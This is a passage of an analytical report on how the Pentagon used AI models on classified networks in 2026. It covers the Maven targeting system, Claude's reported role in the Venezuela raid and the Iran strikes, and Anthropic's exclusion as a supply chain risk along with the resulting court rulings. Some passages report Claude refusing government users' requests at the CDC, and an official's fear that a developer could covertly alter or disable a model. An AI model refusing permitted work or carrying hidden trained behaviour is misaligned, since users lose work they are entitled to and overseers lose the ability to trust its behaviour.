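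This is hard to reconcile with the reports that Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems until 2026. Fortune was more careful, calling it "among the only LLMs [large language models] approved for use" there. An office can have approval to use a service without ever using it, so Claude may have been the only model in wide use even though OpenAI's models were also approved.

**AWS** says DISA has approved its Secret Region at IL6 and its government cloud at IL4 and IL5. It has also run a top-secret cloud for the intelligence agencies since 2014. Claude reached classified users through Palantir's software in Amazon's cloud, under a partnership that Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced in November 2024. The department later tried to remove Anthropic as a supplier.

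AWS's classified business kept growing after the May agreement. On June 30, the company opened a secret cloud for defense contractors and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, as Konkel reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026).

**Oracle**, which joined the list a few hours late, was also an established government cloud provider. It told customers in May that it ran ten cloud regions for the US government, covering every level from IL2 to top secret. In February, Oracle (2026) announced an $88 million order from the Air Force for cloud services at several classification levels. In March it introduced an isolated cloud where, it said, defense contractors could work together on classified programs.

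In its statement on the May agreement, Oracle promised that the department could "build, deploy, and scale any model, without vendor lock-in". This sales pitch describes Oracle's role well, since the company provides a place to run models and the department can change models without changing clouds. The department could still become dependent on Oracle's cloud.

It is harder to establish what the May agreements gave the department that it didn't already have from these three. GeekWire wrote that the deals would give the companies' AI systems access to IL6 and IL7 networks, but Microsoft's systems had been approved for secret and top-secret work for over a year. Michael said the companies had agreed "to sign up to work with us on classified networks", which these three were already doing. The most likely addition is the language on lawful use, since a new agreement would be a convenient way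 to carry out Hegseth's "any lawful use" order with the hosts.

If so, the hosts' acceptable-use terms matter, and they are the least visible part of the arrangement. Oracle's release lists no exceptions to "lawful use". The published restrictions on classified clouds mostly bind the companies. DISA limits what they may do with the department's data, and C# Corner's *Microsoft Advances AI Capabilities in Azure* relays Microsoft's assurance that it doesn't train commercial models on data from its secret or top-secret clouds. Microsoft also includes content-safety tools among its AI services for classified clouds, but Phillips did not say whether military customers have to turn them on.

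Hosting can also make it unclear which company's limits apply. An office could in principle use an OpenAI model through Microsoft's service or under the department's agreement with OpenAI. These are separate contracts, and one might include restrictions that the other doesn't.

### Which companies had approval

The authorization rules help explain why reporters disagreed on May 1 about whether all eight companies had approval. DISA authorizes products, not companies. A company without an earlier classified contract would also have to sign one before it could get its own IL6 cloud authorized, and some companies were still finalizing their contracts. Microsoft and AWS were already publicly known to have products authorized at the secret level, and Oracle advertised support for IL6.

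The model makers' position was less clear. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the department had already deployed OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools for military use. Federal News Network wrote that it was unclear when the models would be available on the classified networks. DISA keeps a catalog of authorized cloud products, so the department could have clarified this for IL6 by publishing a list of the authorized models.

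By September, two of the models were clearly in use. Michael told reporters that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, had finished moving off Claude "months ago" and that its users were working with Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT, according to Vincent. He said they liked ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no measurements, and he had a strong incentive to present the change as an improvement.

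Michael's account also lends some support to the claims of a faster process, because both models were working on a classified system within months of the break with Anthropic. The evidence is weak for OpenAI, because Microsoft had brought OpenAI's models into the secret and top-secret clouds a year earlier. A company that had never worked on classified networks, such as NVIDIA or Reflection, would be a better test, but Michael mentioned neither in his remarks on Maven. Vincent also noted that suppliers and deployment methods vary with the security level, so a model in use on Maven may still be unavailable on another secret system.

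## AI in the Venezuela raid and the Iran war

The public knows more about Maven than any other classified system, so it gives the clearest view of what frontier models do on secret networks. When the Pentagon announced its agreements in May 2026, Maven still used Claude as its language model. By then US forces had reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, and again in a war with Iran.

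### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, is essentially a shared map on which military staff can find a target, pick a unit to strike it and give the order without switching programs.

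The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Much of its detail comes from people who built or sold the system, because it draws on video demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

By 2024, Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into Maven. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analyzing it. With the data already on the map, the work goes roughly like this:

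| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Combine | Puts drone and satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Work from the same picture |
| Detect | Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets | Review and validate the labels |
| Analyze | A language model answers questions, works through documents and looks for patterns in the detections | Ask the questions and judge the answers |
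| Match | An algorithm proposes and ranks units that could strike, using factors such as time, distance and fuel | Select the target and the unit |
| Strike | Shows live feeds of the effects | Order the strike and assess the damage |

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, outlines the older and slower process that Maven serves. When a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes to the commander. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for units. Maven shortens some of these stages, but department policy still requires a human to select every target.

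These approvals establish different things. An analyst who confirms that a yellow box contains a building has not confirmed who uses the building. Confirming that requires other, up-to-date records.

The performance figures CSIS collected measure speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. On the first day of the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. CSIS concluded that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gave no error rates to support this.

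### What a language model adds

Computer vision did much of this work before Claude was introduced. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and maps, told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. CSIS did not report how the official arrived at these estimates.

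Sean Batir, the agency's chief technology officer for Maven until 2025, said that a language model can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. He said it can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Palantir's documents describe more routine functions, such as answering questions about uploaded files and searching a library of rules on which intelligence the US may share with allies.

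Accounts differ on how directly Claude was involved in choosing targets. Defense One called Claude an apparent add-on, since the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage predate large language models. On this account, Claude helped coordinate Maven's other models, much like a sophisticated interface, but did not recommend targets itself. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, described a more active system that commanders could use to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. He wrote that after a strike, the combined system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

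The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Klare was describing Maven and Claude together, and other parts of Maven may do the ranking. But in practice it is hard to separate providing an interface from making recommendations. If an officer asks for the ten most important missile batteries and the model compiles the answer, it influences which sites the officer looks at first, even if it never proposes a strike.

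### Claude and the capture of Maduro

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the military used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, relying on an unnamed senior administration official for its account. Claude's role is much less clear. Defense One referred to reports that Pentagon leaders had planned the mission with Anthropic's tools, while CSIS wrote only that the military had used Claude through "an unspecified Palantir system". That description could cover anything from summarizing reports to comparing plans for the raid.

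The raid became important to the contract dispute because of an alleged conversation. The official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used in the raid. The official said the executive asked "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", because people had been shot. An Anthropic spokesperson flatly denied this, saying the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

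Neither account is strong evidence. The official was on one side of a difficult negotiation and was describing the tone of a conversation between employees of two companies. Anthropic's denial is on the record, but it excludes technical discussions, so it does not rule out an exchange that one company considered routine and the other took as criticism. Axios quoted nobody from Palantir, whose executive would be the best witness.

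Anthropic did not deny that the military had used Claude in the raid. Its spokesperson said that government use of Claude for intelligence was in line with the company's usage policy. From what is known, the operation did not clearly cross either of Anthropic's red lines. It did not involve mass surveillance of Americans, and there are no reports that it used fully autonomous weapons. The official's complaint was about a supplier that might object to a lawful mission after the fact. According to Axios, the episode brought the tensions to a crisis point. The department later declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier.

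### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Central Command used Claude in the strikes anyway. The Wall Street Journal reported that the uses included "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

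The president's order gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase out Anthropic's products, according to Fox News (2026), so Central Command did not have to stop using them that day, although some reports present this as the military ignoring a ban. The department was still using the company's technology to support operations in Iran when it formally designated Anthropic a risk on March 5, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In April, an appeals court cited the "active military conflict" when it refused to suspend the designation.

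"Target identification" is the most serious of the three reported uses and also the vaguest. It could mean finding sites nobody had noticed, or gathering what several agencies already knew about a site on a target list. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, relayed reports that the Pentagon was using AI more broadly in the Iran war, to generate hundreds of target recommendations, pinpoint and rank the targets, and evaluate whether striking them would be legal. Those reports concern the military's AI systems in general, so they don't show that Claude did all of these things.

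Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the military's account on March 11. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop. He said AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. By then, US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. The White House later put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, according to Klare, or about 340 a day.

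Cooper's statement is consistent with department policy and with what is known of Maven's design, but it leaves open how much checking comes before each decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every minute and a half. Many teams work at once and planners can prepare targets long before a war, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Still, reviewing options with the same care takes more people as the software produces them faster, and the department promotes Maven with figures showing that it needs fewer people. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, worried that approval "could end up just being a mere formality" if officers came to rely on the machine's output.

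### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Reports of the death toll vary, from 120 children in The Intercept to 175 people in Defense One. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible.

There is no good public evidence that AI caused the strike, or that anyone used Claude to select the school as a target. The inquiry mainly found that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target records were out of date, according to Just Security, a website on law and security policy. The school building had once belonged to the military base next door. A fence went up between them at some point from 2013 to 2016, Defense One reported, but the agency apparently missed the change. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable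 intelligence error on the target list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources for the claim in its headline.

Most of these sources are unnamed, and military officials have a reason to blame an old record rather than Maven, because the military is investing heavily in Maven. The finding was also preliminary. Investigators were reportedly still considering whether an AI-assisted targeting system had contributed, though officials called that unlikely.

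The closest thing to a direct link is Klare's statement that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". If that is right, AI was involved, even though the underlying mistake was in the data. But Klare also called AI's role unclear and judged outdated maps the most likely cause, so his statement does not settle the matter.

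Some critics doubt that human error and AI can be separated. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argued that targeting systems shape how people process intelligence. Defense One inferred from the strike that Maven had let staff choose targets faster than they could verify them. The general worry is reasonable, but Defense One's explanation fits this case poorly. The faulty record was about a decade old, and the strike came on the first day, when planners were presumably working from lists they had prepared in advance. Speed could still have mattered indirectly if the lists were so long that nobody had time to recheck each entry.

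Someone could have caught the error. Semafor reported that public information showed a school at the site and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who had only the old information and did not compare new images with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt it. Software is well suited to comparing images, so better use of AI might have prevented the strike.

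Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in it, according to The Intercept. Anthropic cannot see what the military does with Claude on closed networks, so his answer is believable but is not evidence of whether the tools were used.

### Autonomous drones on NVIDIA chips

With Maven, a person gives the order to strike. On August 24, the New York Times described the use of "fully autonomous" drones guided by machine-learning software running on NVIDIA chips. The Intercept summarized that report in one sentence without identifying who operated the drones or where, so its summary does not show that the US military was using them. If the US military was using them, DoD Directive 3000.09 would apply.

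A company can make the chip in a drone without supplying the software that steers it. NVIDIA's role here also differs from its role in the May agreement, where it mainly supplies open-weight models for classified networks.

### Replacing Claude

On March 6, the department gave its senior leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, according to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*. The deadline was therefore September 2. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Staff had to remove each connection to Claude separately. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon policy official, told Scientific American that software changes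 there can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in early June. On September 10, Emil Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If both accounts are right, Maven probably switched in June or July. That would mean Claude was the language model in Maven throughout the 38 days in which US forces struck 13,000 targets, and that ChatGPT and Grok arrived later. Public information about frontier models in combat is therefore mostly about Claude, and it is weak evidence of how the newer models perform.

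Michael's claim that Maven users preferred ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok faster than both, does not fill this gap. He was comparing "newer versions" of ChatGPT with a Claude model whose version he did not give. Anthropic could not update Claude on the closed network by itself, so he may have been comparing a new model with an old one. In March his view was more balanced: he said that Claude was good at coding, with OpenAI's Codex "coming up strong", and that xAI had an advantage in real-time content and Google's Gemini in robotics. In February, the senior official who complained to Axios about Anthropic had also conceded that its competitors "are just behind" in specialized government uses. That concession is more credible because it weakened the official's own bargaining position. The competitors may well have caught up by September.

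Michael did not mention Gemini in his remarks on Maven, although Google's models had been among those being tested. Changing the language model also did not make the department less dependent on Palantir. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own long-term place in the budget. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing strikes, according to CSIS.

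It is unclear whether the department finished the move. When Michael gave his figure of about 90%, the 180-day deadline had already passed, and he said the rest was on track for the end of September, Vincent reported. The Russian business outlet BFM.ru (2026) had already reported on August 26 that 90% of Anthropic's products were gone, so either the work had slowed or both numbers were rough estimates. The remaining products may also have been the hardest to remove, since offices tend to leave their most complicated systems until the end. The department had little legal reason to stop, because an appeals court upheld its exclusion of Anthropic from military contracts on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

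## Anthropic's refusal, exclusion and lawsuits

Anthropic is not part of the May agreements because it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful uses". It insisted on keeping limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. It won in California and lost in Washington, so the Pentagon can still exclude it from contracts. In late November 2026, Anthropic's request for a new hearing in Washington was still undecided.

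### The limits and the negotiations

Most of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from e-mails and sworn statements that the two sides filed in court. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarized them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic had always given the department looser terms than its ordinary customers. By January 2026, military users could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, support offensive cyber operations and help with some kinds of intelligence collection. The two limits had been in the terms from the start, and the department had not treated them as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 award.

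The disagreement began in fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged e-mails and draft clauses. Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract came during these talks and must have left Michael little room to compromise.

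### Anthropic's case for the limits

Amodei argued, based on Anthropic's training and testing, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could kill people. In a January 15 email, he told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

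A general could accept this argument without sharing any of Anthropic's politics. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute. But the argument depends on the current state of the product, so it gets weaker as models improve. The department could also reasonably reply that it routinely tests weapons and can judge for itself when one is ready.

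Anthropic's argument on surveillance was mainly about the law. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance of Americans that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote current law. A rule written when an analyst had to read each file may protect people much less once software can read all the files. Anthropic also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

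One objection is that Congress should fix outdated laws, and that a company filling the gaps by contract is making public policy without being elected. But a seller can normally decline work it thinks is wrong, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

Anthropic objected on principle as well as on technical grounds. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. The company told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Better test results would therefore probably have settled the weapons dispute sooner than the surveillance dispute.

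### The department's case against them

The department's main complaint was that the limits gave a supplier a veto over military operations. As his most concrete example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines.

If that is accurate, it's a good argument against that arrangement, because the military shouldn't have to wait for a company to answer the phone during a missile attack. But the call was a way to relax a limit, not an extra restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

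Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), made the department's case more generally in an AFPI statement after Lin's ruling. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought it could not expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This seems to me the department's best point, because a supplier that withdraws before a contract starts causes some delay, whereas one whose product is already in use can cause a crisis by disputing what its terms mean.

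The department also argued that Anthropic could change the model. In a March 2 memo, Michael warned that the company could "disable" Claude or alter its behavior during a war. The government dropped that form of the argument after Anthropic showed that it has no access to Claude on the department's networks. By summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly train a restriction into a future version of Claude before delivering it.

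That worry is harder to dismiss, because nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will refuse to do, and testers find only the behavior they think to test for. But the worry applies to every developer, as the government conceded, and the department decides whether to install a new version. Signing the department's terms would not have resolved the worry either, because a company that agrees to "all lawful uses" can still alter its model. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation simply by accepting those terms.

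### The ultimatum and the refusal

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and Heck. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses".

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency, or that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

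Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions.

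Hegseth also declared in his post that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that went well beyond the department's own purchases. Read literally, it would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to do its accounts.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform that day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury followed on Monday.

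### The formal designations

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The reasoning came from a four-page memo in which Michael described how a "potentially manageable" business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it asked for an approval role. He said it rose further when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and when its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the Maduro raid.

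On the morning of March 4, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that Anthropic was a hostile company that might sabotage its software. A kinder reading is that Michael was still negotiating and saw the designation as leverage. That explains the e-mail but doesn't help the government much in court, because the law allows an exclusion only when it is "necessary to protect national security".

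The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The appeals court dated this order March 6 and quoted its instruction to act "as soon as practical", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin dated it March 5.

Hegseth relied on two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the military's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the government. Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under the 2018 law. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, and filed both cases on March 9.

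| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation | The designation and the exclusion that followed |
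| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocked all three | April 8: the court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the department, 2 to 1 |

### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Lin's March 26 injunction restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before the two social media posts. Under it, the department could still lawfully stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

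In August she ruled on the full case. She readily rejected Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorized the ban, although Hegseth had never withdrawn it.

A more serious question was whether Anthropic fit the definition of a supply chain risk. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Congress passed section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks. The law describes the acts of spies and saboteurs, and Lin concluded that it does not cover a company that argues openly about contract terms. The government argued that a company this stubborn might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin called this an "inferential leap" because the department had found no sign that Anthropic had tampered with anything or planned to.

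She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none discussed an alternative. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganization, but the department had not changed the rule.

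On free speech, Lin had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for what it said or for what it refused to sign. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, noting that the limits had been in place for two years and that no department record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

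The timing alone doesn't prove much, because the dispute became public in the same weeks that the talks were breaking down. Michael's memo is much better evidence, because he listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had gone up, and it is hard to see how that conduct would make a model more likely to fail in combat.

At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

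Lin also held that the department had violated due process by acting before Anthropic could respond. She thought a response would have made a real difference, because the company could have explained that it had no way to access Claude on military networks. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

Lin ruled for the government on a few points, rejecting Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and finding for several agencies that had not taken part in the ban or had taken only interim steps. She refused to delay her final order for seven days, according to the case summary *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026). The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit was still pending in October.

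### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the Washington case, three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while they considered it, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

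At the May 19 hearing, two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including 149 former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Thayer filed the only brief supporting the department.

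On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "manipulate" its function or use. Katsas noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company doesn't want it to perform, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He added that the dispute over a recent overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. He concluded that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk the law covers.

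On this reading, a developer can manipulate its own product through ordinary safety training, because the training changes the model's design in a way that affects what the customer can do. The developer does not have to hide anything or wish the customer harm.

The wording gives Katsas some support, since "any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary" and "manipulate" is wider than "subvert". But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

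Lin's account also makes the evidence behind the ruling look weaker. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation was based on one executive's reported comment, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use before the department took any action.

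The two limits that caused the dispute were in the contract. They did not depend on anything Anthropic had built into the model, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas's reasoning therefore works only if the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would also enforce them through training. That fear isn't absurd, given how openly Anthropic describes training values into Claude, but it is a prediction, and the department had no evidence that Anthropic had trained the limits into the model.

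**Due process.** Katsas held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly, explained its reasons, and offered a fair chance to contest the decision. The 2018 law normally requires notice first, but lets an agency head delay it when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Lin had seen no urgency in the California case. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from August that faulted the department for putting the company Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies" without first letting it respond.

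Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is constitutionally protected speech and that the exclusion hurt the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. Michael kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay, and the department acted only once Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas read Hegseth's post, including its insults, as a complaint about that refusal.

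This convincingly explains why the relationship ended. It explains less convincingly why the department did more than end it, or why Michael counted the company's statements to the press as a security risk. Both judges considered much the same sequence of events, but Lin gave more weight to the government's language and Katsas gave more to the order of events.

Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering deceptive acts. In her view, a supplier that openly states in its contract what its product may not be used for is not manipulating anything, so the law did not authorize the exclusion. She sided with Anthropic on that ground and did not reach the free speech claim. Under her reading, the department could still reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another supplier, but it could not use a law against tampering to do so.

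I think Henderson has the stronger argument about the statute. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading almost any of them could qualify as a risk. The main protection left would be the requirement that an exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available, which is weak if courts defer heavily to the secretary on both points. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly criticizes the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, so its reaction was predictable, but the problem is real. Some of the companies on the May list reportedly negotiated their own safeguards, and they now have to consider how the department might describe those safeguards in a future dispute.

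### Why both rulings can stand

The two rulings can both be right because the statutes they apply are worded differently. Lin decided that Anthropic is not an adversary that might subvert military systems, while Katsas decided that it is a person that might manipulate a product.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because Lin found unlawful retaliation and a due process violation, and Katsas found neither. Part of the difference is that Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to the whole government and Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic, which are much easier to see as punishment. But she applied the same conclusions to the designation itself. Neither court has to follow the other, so the disagreement can last until the full D.C. Circuit, the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court resolves it.

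Civilian agencies don't have to follow Trump's ban, and military contractors can use Claude for non-military work. The department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on defense contracts, so Anthropic's loss in Washington matters more for the classified networks than its win in California.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three D.C. Circuit judges who issued the ruling, or failing that the full court, to reconsider it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes the petition. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court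 and D.C. Circuit decisions.

The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, so I am less confident than he is. But the split vote and the conflict with Lin's ruling make Anthropic's request stronger than most.

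A win for Anthropic would remove the designation but would not put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks. Lin said repeatedly that the department may choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic had offered from the start to help it switch to another supplier.

### Mythos and the May agreements

The government kept dealing with Anthropic while fighting the company in court. On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

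The report about the NSA is surprising because the agency is part of the Defense Department, whose staff were under orders to remove Anthropic's products. The D.C. Circuit had also just left the designation in force. Lin cited the reports and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. She did not establish what the NSA used Mythos for or under what terms.

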